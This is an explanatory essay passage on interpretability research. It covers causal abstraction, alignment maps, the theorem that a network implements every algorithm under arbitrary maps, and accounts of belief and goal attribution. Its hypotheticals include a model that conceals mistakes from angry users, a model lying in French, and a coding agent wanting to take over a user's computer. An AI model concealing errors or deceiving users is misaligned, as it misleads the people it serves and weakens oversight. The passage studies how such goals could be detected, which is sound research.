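That network has weights chosen by hand to make the algorithm easy to find. *Causal Abstraction* reports that looking at the weights of a network trained on the same task gives no insight into whether it implements the algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues could not find any grouping of the trained network's units that matched the algorithm.

Connectionist researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Smolensky explained in the 1980s that training tends to spread each piece of information over many units, and that each unit helps store several pieces. Training rewards correct outputs, and a network can produce them without a separate unit for each variable. The next layer takes weighted sums of all the units, so it can use a quantity spread over ten units about as easily as one stored in a single unit.

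*Causal Abstraction* has a simple example with two units. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 only if both are 1. Instead of storing the inputs separately, its hidden layer stores them rotated by 20 degrees:

y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂

y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The final step undoes the rotation. It computes 1.28y₁ + 0.60y₂, which equals x₁ + x₂ apart from rounding, and outputs 1 if the total is 2.

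To test the hypothesis that y₁ stores the first input and y₂ the second, we take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source. The hidden values are (0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.94, −0.34) for the source. If y₁ stored the first input, copying it from the source to the base would change the first input to 1 and leave the second at 1, so the network should output 1. Instead, the hidden values become (0.94, 0.94), the total is about 1.77, and the network outputs 0. The output is wrong because the intervention changed the stored inputs from (0, 1) to about (0.56, 1.20), as undoing the rotation shows. It altered both inputs and left neither at 0 or 1.

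If we undo the rotation before the swap, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). Copying the source's first number into the base gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives hidden values of (1.28, 0.60). The total is now 2, and the network outputs 1, as it should. The network implemented the algorithm from the start, but the two individual units did not correspond to the algorithm's variables.

The rotation is an example of an alignment map, an invertible re-coding of a network's activations into new variables. Geiger and colleagues call an algorithm an abstraction under translation if it is a constructive abstraction of the re-coded network. An invertible map discards no information, so the re-coded model is the same network described in different variables. To intervene on one of the new variables, researchers re-code the activations, change that variable and convert the result back into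 activations. This usually changes many units at once.

In the trained hierarchical equality network, rotating the units in a hidden layer was enough to reveal the step-by-step algorithm. Researchers used a method called distributed alignment search to learn the rotation instead of guessing it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

A rotation is a linear map, so each new variable is a weighted sum of the old ones. According to the linear representation hypothesis, linear representations are enough to analyse neural networks, however complicated their behaviour. If so, researchers can look for directions in a model's activations, as they did with persona vectors, and don't have to consider more elaborate encodings.

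Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear methods to find variables in language models for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, truthfulness and much else. These successes show that linear representations are common, but they are weaker evidence that other kinds are rare, because the researchers assumed that any structure they were looking for would be linear.

Some small networks are known exceptions. Csordás and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to repeat it afterwards. They found "onion" representations, in which a direction stands for a symbol and the order of magnitude along it stands for the symbol's position. Suppose the magnitude for each position is a tenth of the one before. The sequence A, B, A then puts 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 along A's direction and 0.1 along B's. To tell whether A is in third place, we have to read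 the second decimal digit of 1.01, and no weighted sum can do that for every sequence.

Li and colleagues reported that a model trained on games of Othello represents the board non-linearly, but Geiger and colleagues cite later work by Nanda and colleagues as evidence for a linear representation. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a variable of an algorithm non-linearly. *Causal Abstraction* nevertheless treats the hypothesis that networks store such variables linearly as too restrictive to build into a definition of implementation, and leaves the question of which representations networks use to experiment.

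But a definition that allows any invertible map gives some surprising results. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the task, with variables D₁ and D₂ in place of B₁ and B₂. D₁ represents whether the first pair matches. D₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four objects, and the output C copies it. No other variable depends on D₁, so changing it doesn't affect the output, whereas changing B₁ in the step-by-step algorithm always reverses the output. No grouping of the circuit's variables makes the circuit match that algorithm.

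We can match the circuit to the step-by-step algorithm with an alignment map that keeps D₁ as B₁ and defines B₂ as 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. On every input, B₂ is 1 exactly when the second pair matches, and we can recover D₂ from B₁ and B₂, so the map is invertible. Interventions match as well, but to imitate setting B₁ to 0, we have to set D₁ to 0 and also rewire D₂ to check whether the third and fourth objects differ. Many people would say that this builds a new circuit rather than discovering what the old one was doing. Whether the old circuit implements the algorithm therefore depends on which alignment maps we allow. If we allow them all, a theorem from 2025 extends the problem to almost every network and algorithm.

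## Too many mappings from network to algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove, under five assumptions, that if researchers may use any invertible alignment map, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task, however contrived. Putnam's argument about rocks fails once we ask how the rock would have responded to changes. That objection doesn't apply to the newer theorem, because its definition of implementation already requires the network to respond correctly to interventions.

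### The theorem and its assumptions

Take any algorithm and any network for the same task. According to the theorem, each hidden layer has an alignment map under which every interchange intervention on the re-coded network leads to the answer that the algorithm gives under the matching intervention. The theorem assumes that:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them one by one, even if the list never ended.
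2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that makes the network give it, with no tie for first place.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a unit of its own, in the right order, and every layer has at least one unit to spare.
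5. The network gives the correct answer on every input.

The fifth assumption limits what the theorem shows. The algorithm is also correct on every input, so it agrees with the network's top answers before anyone looks for a map. Sutter and colleagues fix in advance how inputs and answers correspond, and allow re-coding only in the steps between them. So the theorem can't show that a network which adds is really multiplying, or that a model which refuses a request is really complying. It leaves open only which steps lead from the request to the refusal.

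The other assumptions seem mild for language models. The first holds because texts are countable. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, satisfies the second with probability 1 if its weights are random and its arithmetic is exact. The third can fail if a model's last layer is too narrow to make every token in the vocabulary the most probable one, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that most models can still produce every token.

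The small hand-built network for hierarchical equality violates the second assumption because its hidden units do not record which object came first. Any algorithm that stores that object therefore fails under every map. When a network discards information, its structure rules out any algorithm that stores that information at a later step.

### A codebook for two inputs

A small network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR) shows why the theorem holds. XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network copies the inputs a and b into two hidden units, then outputs 1 if the units differ by more than 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

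Suppose someone claims that the network runs the following algorithm:

V := 1 if A and B are both 1, and 0 otherwise

C := 1 if at least one of A and B is 1 and V is 0, and 0 otherwise

This gives the right answers, but the network only compares the two inputs and doesn't seem to check whether both are 1. To find V in it anyway, we re-code the two hidden units as a variable u, which stands for V, and a spare variable r.

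| Input | Hidden units | New code (u, r) | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 1) | (2, 2) | 0 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (3, 3) | 0 |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (4, 4) | 1 |

Either number in the code is enough to identify the input, and V is 1 exactly when u is 4. We take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and copy u from the source. The code becomes (4, 2), which no input produces. Under the algorithm, setting V to 1 on this base would make the answer 0. We can still choose which hidden state (4, 2) stands for, so we pick one on which the network happens to answer 0, such as (7, 7). The intervention then has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

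There are 12 mixed codes like this, and the algorithm requires the output 0 for five of them and 1 for the other seven. The network outputs 0 on infinitely many unused hidden states and 1 on infinitely many others, so we can match each mixed code to its own unused hidden state with the required output. We can then extend the map to all other pairs of numbers without changing these matches. Interchange intervention accuracy is then 100%.

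We can do the same for a rival algorithm in which V is 1 if at least one input is 1, and C is 1 if V is 1 and the inputs are not both 1. On the base (0, 1), with V copied from (1, 1), this algorithm predicts the answer 1, so we let (4, 2) stand for (7, 0) instead. The network hasn't changed, and both algorithms fit it perfectly. The two codebooks differ only in which activations they label "V = 1 on the input (0, 1)". They agree on how the network would respond to any particular pair of activations, because we wrote both by checking its responses, so no experiment on the network could show that one of them is wrong.

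The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Since the inputs are countable and the real numbers are not, there is always a code in which each number alone identifies the input. When an intervention overwrites the other units, the spare unit keeps a record of what has happened so far. The third assumption ensures that hidden states exist for the mixed codes. If one setting of the activations gives an answer a strictly higher score than every other, all settings close enough to it do so too, and there are uncountably many of these. The proof does not require the map to be continuous, so two nearly identical activations may receive completely different codes. Sutter and colleagues compare the construction to extreme overfitting.

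### Experiments with trained and random networks

Because a map can exist without anyone being able to find it, Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps on real networks, beginning with a small one that solved the hierarchical equality task with over 99% accuracy. They tested the three algorithms from Geiger and colleagues' earlier experiments: comparing both pairs, comparing only the first pair, and registering the first object.

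They tried each algorithm with three classes of map. For the simplest, they left the units as they were and searched for the best group of them. The second class consisted of linear maps that rotate or reflect the activations. The third consisted of reversible neural networks, which can bend and stretch the activations.

For the two algorithms that compare pairs, linear maps worked much worse in the network's third layer than in earlier layers. Geiger and colleagues had found the same pattern, and it suggests that the network uses the comparisons early and then discards them. With the reversible network as the map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of a variable depended on the class of map.

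The third algorithm's accuracy, by contrast, stayed at about 50% under all three classes of map, roughly what guessing between two answers would achieve. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible network, since further tests suggested that the hidden units do encode the first object. The theorem doesn't strictly guarantee a map here, because the task's inputs are real numbers and therefore uncountable, although a computer can store only finitely many of them. In practice, some algorithms are much harder to find than others, even with powerful maps.

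The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. As training went on, simpler maps gradually did better too.

The same thing happened with language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks a name accordingly. Sutter and colleagues tested it on four models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Only the two with at least 160 million weights learned the task. Yet with a reversible network as the map, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size. For the two smallest models, the match was worse after training than before.

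These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They also show a weakness in interchange intervention accuracy. Encoding activations with an alignment map and then decoding them leaves them unchanged, so a random model still gives its own wrong answers when nobody intervenes. It can score 100% only because the test leaves out runs without an intervention. Strictly, the algorithm is not an abstraction of such a model, since the two disagree on ordinary inputs. The map has learned to push the activations into states that happen to yield the right name, which the model cannot do on its own.

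Sutter and colleagues also trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another. Accuracy was low, which suggests the map had learned facts about particular names rather than a general way to find their order.

### Allowing only linear or simple maps

The most obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. This blocks the proof, because a linear map has too few adjustable numbers to act as a codebook. A codebook needs a separate entry for every mixture of one input with another, but a rotation of 16 units has 120 adjustable numbers, however many inputs there are.

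Linear maps may also be the right ones, since each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the one before. But units then apply a non-linear function, and several layers together can extract much that a single weighted sum can't. Sutter and colleagues conclude that we have no prior reason to expect every variable to be represented linearly. They cite findings that models place the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix. These cases may be weaker evidence against linear maps than they appear, because a linear map can still find the plane containing the circle. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe such features as linear but multidimensional.

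A bigger problem is that a method which allows only linear maps can't be used to test whether networks store their variables linearly. We could compare the results of different maps instead. For the Pythia model with 410 million weights, using an eight-layer reversible network as the map gave nearly perfect accuracy both before training and throughout it. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to count this in favour of linear representation, but admit that they can't justify this formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they too may have learned part of it.

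We could instead allow every map but penalise complicated ones. The experiments give this some support, since trained networks needed simpler maps than random networks did. But we would have to decide how heavy the penalty should be. Suppose a linear map makes one algorithm match 90% of interventions, and a two-layer reversible network makes another algorithm match 97%. The weights determine both percentages, but which algorithm we choose also depends on how much extra accuracy we require to justify an extra layer.

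Researchers faced the same choice with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe may memorise the answers instead of finding them in the network. Some researchers proposed controlling for how much a probe can memorise, others proposed reporting the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and others measured how short a description of the answers the probe allows. Sutter and colleagues say that the debate was never resolved and that it now arises for causal abstraction.

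### Requiring natural states or independent content

Geiger and colleagues consider two other restrictions. One, for which they cite Godfrey-Smith (2009), is to accept only mappings onto natural states of the system. Our codebook would fail this test, because the hidden state (7, 7) has nothing in common with the other states in which V is 1 except the role we gave it. Lewis called quus "worse by a disjunction", and he could say the same of our codebook.

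Naturalness works well for such extreme cases. It is less helpful when the candidates are a direction, a circle and a helix, because we can't learn from physics which of these is most natural for a network. We could instead require every intervention to leave the activations in a state that some input produces. This would exclude (7, 7), but also ordinary experiments. In the XOR network, the hidden units record both inputs exactly, so any change to V alone creates a combination that no input produces.

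The other restriction is that a network's states must already represent what the algorithm's variables stand for. If the algorithm has a variable for "the two shapes match", some state of the network must represent that the two shapes match, for a reason other than its place in the algorithm.

Whether this helps depends on what gives a state its meaning. Geiger and colleagues use three criteria from work by Harding. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. The first two are easy to satisfy. In the XOR network, u carries perfect information about whether both inputs are 1, and changing u changes the answers.

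The third is more demanding, because it raises Kripke's puzzle again. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as a match. It misrepresents that pair only if we say the network runs the usual comparison algorithm, rather than one with the exception written in. Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for choosing the usual algorithm, even though it fits the network less well. The usual algorithm is simpler, and a larger system around the network might treat the odd answer as a mistake and correct it.

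Both reasons seem sensible, but neither makes meaning independent of the choice of algorithm, as this reply requires. Appealing to simplicity brings back the question of how to measure it. Appealing to the larger system works only if there is one, and it implies that two identical networks could run different algorithms because only one of them has a teacher. A theory that appealed to what training selected a state for would have the same implication, since identical weights can have different histories. Such theories could narrow down which algorithms a network implements, but partly by using facts from outside the network.

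### Accepting the theorem

Geiger and colleagues accept the result and keep the permissive definition. They hold that a network does implement all these algorithms, but that most of the implementations explain very little.

Their defence rests on a theory of explanation centred on control, in which explaining something means identifying what we could change to alter it. An alignment map that satisfies the definition guarantees this control, because for every intervention on the algorithm it supplies one on the network with the same effect. The control is also modular, meaning we can change one variable and leave the others alone. They suggest reading the theorem as a recipe for building such controls, and compare it to older results that let us infer something about a system's internal structure from its successful behaviour.

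The recipe is less useful than this suggests. Suppose an engineer wants to set V to 1 in the XOR network on the input (0, 1). She looks up the code (4, 2) and writes (7, 7) into the hidden units, and the output becomes 0, as the algorithm predicts. But the codebook's author chose (7, 7) because the network outputs 0 there, so the engineer learns nothing about the network from the algorithm that the author didn't have to find out first.

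A similar dispute arose over less contrived mappings. Makelov and colleagues showed that changing one part of a model's activations can alter its behaviour by switching on a pathway that is normally inactive. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model normally uses that part. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still allows prediction and control. Both claims can be true, because a method can control a system well without revealing how it usually works.

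Geiger and colleagues accept a version of this point. They say that we seldom want to understand a fixed network on fixed inputs, and that a good explanation should also help us predict what the system will do on new inputs or after further training. Only some mappings do this, presumably those that use states "native to how the system works". They add that Sutter and colleagues couldn't learn the required maps even with reversible networks, but this is true only of the algorithm that registers the first object. For the two that compare pairs, the learned maps were nearly perfect.

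Their position is consistent, but it makes "this network implements that algorithm" a very weak claim. For a large network that preserves information about its inputs, the claim adds almost nothing to saying that the network gets the answers right. People who ask how a model works usually want to know which implementation explains its behaviour, and the answer depends partly on what they want to explain. Once they have settled that, the network's behaviour determines how well a given mapping predicts it.

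### Many interpretations without any re-coding

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a strict enough limit on maps would leave a single algorithm, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They considered only individual units and groups of units, without rotating or re-coding the activations.

Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that can do the task alone, by deleting all the other units and connections and running what was left. They found 85 circuits that made no errors. They then tried to label every unit in each circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value the unit's activation tracks. On average a circuit had about 536 consistent labellings, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. The true number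 is higher, because they didn't allow a gate to occupy more than one unit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for places where the network might implement it. They counted 56 suitable formulas for XOR and tested two. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1. The other checks for "A without B" and "B without A". They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

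Larger networks had more interpretations. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one interpretation.

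Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, though only up to four gates. This suggests that a network has less spare capacity when it performs more tasks, which might help with language models because they perform so many. But language models are also vastly larger, and nobody can run such a search on them. Méloux and colleagues also examined a network bigger than those trained on gates, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last layers.

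Not all the interpretations in these counts are rivals. If a circuit still works after researchers delete the rest of the network, it is sufficient for the task, but the intact network may not rely on it. Méloux and colleagues also count two interpretations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units. A network might do the same computation twice, where either copy would be enough, and then both interpretations would be true. Mappings to two different algorithms are harder to reconcile if we think the network can have only one. But each mapping correctly predicts the effects of the interventions it covers, so the evidence for one isn't evidence against the other.

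### Comparing results with a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. If we check 200 unrelated regions and accept any result that chance would produce only 5% of the time, we should expect about ten false discoveries.

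*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same kind of failure in research on neural networks. In its simplest example, BERT with random weights processes 300 film reviews. Some of the model's activations correlate with whether a review is positive, and a probe predicts this better than chance, although the model has learned nothing. A standard correction removes the false correlations. Other cases are harder to correct because the effect is larger than chance but no larger than a random network would produce.

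Such cases also arise with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. Researchers often treat the features an autoencoder finds as the concepts the model uses, but a feature that looks meaningful to a person is not enough to show that training put a concept there.

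The proposed remedy is to treat an interpretation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would apply the same method to a network with the same architecture but random weights, and believe the result for the trained network only if it is clearly better. Depending on what they want to rule out, they could instead compare the trained network with, for example, a partly trained copy or a network with one block of weights reset. In the paper's experiments on probes, the test eliminated some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

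This test would help interpret the Pythia results. The eight-layer map succeeds about equally well before and after training, so its success with the trained model is no evidence that the model learned the algorithm. A linear map does much better after training than before, which is some evidence that the model did learn it. The comparison lets us judge a class of maps by its results, without assuming that networks store everything linearly.

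However, when two interpretations both pass a comparison with random networks, the comparison doesn't show which to choose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the test a low bar for this reason, and describes two remaining problems. The first is underspecification, where there is too little evidence to distinguish between explanations. Allowing fewer kinds of explanation may help. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. Researchers then need more targeted interventions to see how the mechanisms interact.

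The paper also recommends that researchers state which questions an interpretation is meant to answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. Two interpretations are then equivalent for that purpose if they give the same answers to every question on the list. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

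Two interpretations may be equivalent for one purpose and not for another. All 45,543 labelled circuits give the same answers for the XOR network, but they differ on which units we could delete without causing errors, because they are labellings of 85 different circuits. Those 85 don't contradict one another on this point, since each is a set of units and connections that can do the task alone. An engineer can confirm each one by deleting the rest of the network, without deciding which logic gates the remaining units compute.

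## Beliefs and goals: found in the system or supplied by the interpreter

Whether a coding agent wants to finish its user's task or take over the user's computer matters much more than which logic gates a three-unit layer computes. Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, which are attitudes towards a proposition, such as that it is raining. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that an AI system might believe that banks often deny loans to members of some group, or might have this as a goal. Finding the concepts of a loan and of that group active in the network is not enough to show that the system has either attitude.

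Some people deny that AI systems have beliefs, because they think belief requires a mind. Chalmers avoids this dispute by allowing "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have, since it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims at 70. But we still need an account of what determines which attitudes a system has.

### Three accounts of belief

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia. It almost always answers "Canberra" in English and "Sydney" in French, however we word the question. Philosophers would give different reasons for saying that it does or doesn't believe Canberra is the capital.

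Dispositionalists hold that a belief is a pattern of dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) cites Robert Stalnaker's version. Roughly, someone who believes p is disposed to do what would satisfy their desires if p and their other beliefs were true, and someone who desires p is disposed to do what would bring p about if their beliefs were true. In English, but not in French, the model behaves like something that wants to inform us and believes that Canberra is the capital. Eric Schwitzgebel counts anything with only part of the usual pattern as a borderline case of a believer, and Chalmers suggests a similar treatment for models whose answers depend on the prompt.

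The weights fix how often the model gives each answer in each language, but not how much of the pattern a system must show to count as a believer, or how much the French answers should count. Similarly, they didn't fix how much a question about an essay should count towards honesty. Stalnaker also defines belief and desire in terms of each other, so we can't work out the model's beliefs without assuming something about its desires. The French answers could come from a model that believes Canberra is the capital but wants to mislead French speakers.

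Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that to have a belief is to be best interpreted as having it. In 1974 Lewis described the interpreter's task as working out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about him. Chalmers notes that Davidson's interpreter can use only Karl's behaviour, whereas Lewis's can also use what is inside his head.

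An interpreter might say that our model knows the capital but handles French badly, that it has a separate set of beliefs for each language, or that it is lying in French. The best interpretation is the one that makes the most sense of everything else the model does. For example, if it correctly says in French that Australia's parliament sits in Canberra, it may only have misunderstood the word "capitale".

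Despite its name, interpretationism need not make beliefs depend on the interpreter. If fixed standards pick out one best interpretation, it is the best whether or not anyone has thought of it, and two identical models have the same beliefs. Beliefs depend on the interpreter only if several interpretations are equally good, or if people may reasonably use different standards. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern in some data is real if we can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing them, and that beliefs are real in this sense. But he accepted that two people may find different patterns in the same behaviour, one simpler and the other with fewer exceptions, and he thought there might be no further fact about which is right. For example, "It believes that Canberra is the capital" is a simpler description of our model than one that treats the two languages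 separately, but it gets every French answer wrong.

Interpretationists also disagree about how strong their claim is. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, William Child distinguishes a constitutive version, on which having a belief consists in being interpretable as having it, from a weaker version, on which the two merely always go together.

Representationalists, including Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that to believe something, a system must have an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. They can therefore distinguish between two models that give exactly the same answers, naming Canberra as Australia's capital in English and Sydney in French. One model might use the same stored fact for both questions, with a fault near the output turning "Canberra" into "Sydney" in French. The other might use separate stores with different contents. A representationalist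 can say that the first model believes Canberra is the capital and the second has conflicting beliefs. An interpretationist who considers only behaviour has to treat the two models alike.

Separate stores are a realistic possibility. In 2022 Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J, an early language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, which suggests that the edit had changed something like a belief. But Chalmers reports that such edits are fragile. The model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", and the method treats "Cheese" and "Fromage" separately.

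### One policy, opposite goals

The possibility that our model is lying in French is an example of a general problem about inferring goals from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem for people, but their argument applies equally to machines. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the philosopher David Armstrong.)

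"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes an agent in three parts. Its policy specifies what it does in every situation. Its reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the agent wants to do it. Its planner turns any reward function into a policy, and includes all the agent's rationality and irrationality. A planner and a reward function fit an agent if together they produce its policy.

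Suppose that a model has made a mistake, that it can either admit or conceal it, and that it always admits it. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for admitting | Reward for concealing | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Admit |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Admit |
| Admits, whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Admit |

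The first row describes a rational agent that wants to admit its mistake. The second describes an agent that wants to conceal it but always does what it wants least. The third describes an agent that doesn't want anything. Its planner would produce the same policy whatever the rewards, so the policy doesn't limit what the reward function could be.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that we already know the complete policy, so more tests wouldn't help. The problem is therefore like Kripke's puzzle about quus, which remains even if we know every answer a person would give.

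Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. They argue roughly as follows:

1. From any pair that fits, a short program can calculate the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy.
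2. From the policy, short programs can construct a pair of each kind in the table. For the first kind, the program gives a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else.
3. So these pairs are about as simple as any that fit.
4. If we reverse both the planner and the reward function in a pair that fits, we get another pair that fits, and the reversal adds very little to the program.
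5. So simplicity cannot tell us whether an agent wants something or wants the opposite.

The result is more troubling when an agent behaves inconsistently. Suppose the model admits its mistakes to calm users but conceals them from angry ones. We might say it wants to be honest but gives way under pressure. Reversing this pair gives a model that wants to conceal its mistakes but fails to when the user is calm. The method in step 2 gives a third description, in which the model wants to be honest with calm users and dishonest with angry ones, and so always does what it wants.

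Armstrong and Mindermann also think the description most of us would accept is usually more complex than these artificial ones, because it has to specify the agent's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people's wants and irrationality would have to include such details. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and within one person over time, so the policy alone doesn't seem to supply the missing information. If this is right, preferring simpler descriptions would lead us towards the wrong one. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, but the fifth step doesn't depend on it.

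The argument depends on the programming language. We could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the right pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but admit that nobody has a settled account of what makes a language reasonable. This dependence on language is Goodman's point about "grue" and "bleen". Inventing such a language wouldn't help us find the right pair, though, since we would have to know the pair before we could design the language.

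"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that we need "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want and what counts as nearly rational. People must already share many of these, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. One natural assumption is that agents mostly do what serves their desires. This rules out an agent that always does what it wants least, but if a model sometimes deceives angry users, it also favours saying that the model wants to deceive them over saying that it wants to be honest and sometimes fails. To prefer the second description, we also have to assume something about which goals are likely.

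### What the internals add

The blog post *Learning human preferences* distinguishes "black-box" knowledge of an agent's complete policy from "white-box" knowledge of its internals. White-box knowledge helps because a planner is defined for every reward function, whereas an agent's behaviour shows what its planner does with only one.

Suppose the network that always admits its mistakes has one unit holding a score of 1 for admitting and another holding a score of 0 for concealing. If we swap the two scores and the network then conceals its mistake, it doesn't have the planner that admits mistakes regardless of the rewards. That result rules out the third row of the table without any assumption about what agents usually want.

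It doesn't rule out the second row, though. We can call the stored numbers rewards and say the network takes the action with the highest reward, or call them costs, so that the rewards are −1 and 0, and say it takes the action with the lowest reward. Both descriptions correctly predict what happens when we swap the scores or change them in any other way. Reversing the signs is a simple re-coding, like the alignment maps researchers use to look for algorithms.

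We can still reject the second description because of what "want" means. Chalmers thinks it is probably part of the nature of belief and desire that people do what they believe will bring about what they desire. If so, a number that the network consistently acts to minimize does not measure desire. This seems right, and the same principle applies to every network, so the answer doesn't depend on each interpreter's taste, although we don't learn the principle by inspecting the weights.

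The model that gives way to angry users is a harder case. We might find that its internal scores favour admitting the mistake even when the user is angry, but that a separate component overrides them. If removing that component made the model honest with everyone, that would be good evidence that it wants to be honest but gives way under pressure. Someone could reply that the component is itself a desire to avoid quarrels, which is sometimes stronger than its desire to be honest. Both descriptions include the same account of what each part does, and differ only in which parts they count as the model's goals. A trained network also may not have any part that stores its goals separately from everything else.

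### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers calls the project of identifying a system's attitudes "propositional interpretability". Its central challenge is to build a thought logger, a program that would list an AI system's attitudes as they change. In his example, a chess program's log records a goal of winning, a judgement with credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then a goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. So a logger might list only the attitudes active at the time, which are in the activations, and leave out those stored in the weights.

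The logger would start from the system's weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment. It would also need principles of interpretation to derive attitudes from this information. Chalmers describes two common ones. On the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under suitable conditions. On the use principle, what a state represents depends on the processing and behaviour it leads to.

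Researchers tested whether a model that learned Othello from lists of moves held information about the board, and whether it used that information. They trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) gives the error rate as only 1.7%, which is strong evidence that the activations contained the information. When the researchers changed the activations for a black square to those for a white one, the model chose moves that suited the altered board, so it also used the information.

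Chalmers says that theories of content increasingly appeal to both principles, because neither seems to be enough alone. But the two can conflict. Suppose our model answers "Sydney" when asked in French for the capital of Australia, even though a probe can read "Canberra" from its activations, and changing those activations has no effect on its French answers. The model then represents Canberra as the capital according to the information principle but not, at least in French, according to the use principle. Even if we know exactly what the activations do, we still have to decide which principle should count for more.

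Goals are harder to log than beliefs. To train a probe for the position of a black square, researchers need examples in which they know where the black squares are. A probe for goals would need examples of models whose goals they already knew. Chalmers doesn't see an obvious way to extend probing to goals without independent information about them. He also warns that the reasoning a model writes out before answering may omit important attitudes or misstate the model's reasons.

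*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a paper for a 2026 conference, raises a more general objection. If attitudes are whatever the best interpretation assigns, and several incompatible interpretations are equally good, there is no unique series of thoughts to log. The logger's output will depend on choices someone made beforehand. The paper concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or justify much stricter constraints on interpretation.

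In the chess example, a rival log could record that the program wants to lose and has a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will lose, which makes the move just as rational. But suppose that the stored number, here 0.8, rises and falls with the program's real chances of winning. On the information principle, it is then a judgement about winning, and since the program chooses moves that raise the number, it apparently wants to win. Many interpretationists would also reject the rival log because it gives a strong chess program wildly false beliefs about chess. So alternative logs are not all equally good, and the objection has more force in cases like our French example, where reasonable principles conflict.

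We would still face that conflict if we gave up interpretationism, as the conference paper suggests we might. A representationalist also has to say which inner states represent p, and the information and use principles are attempts to do this.

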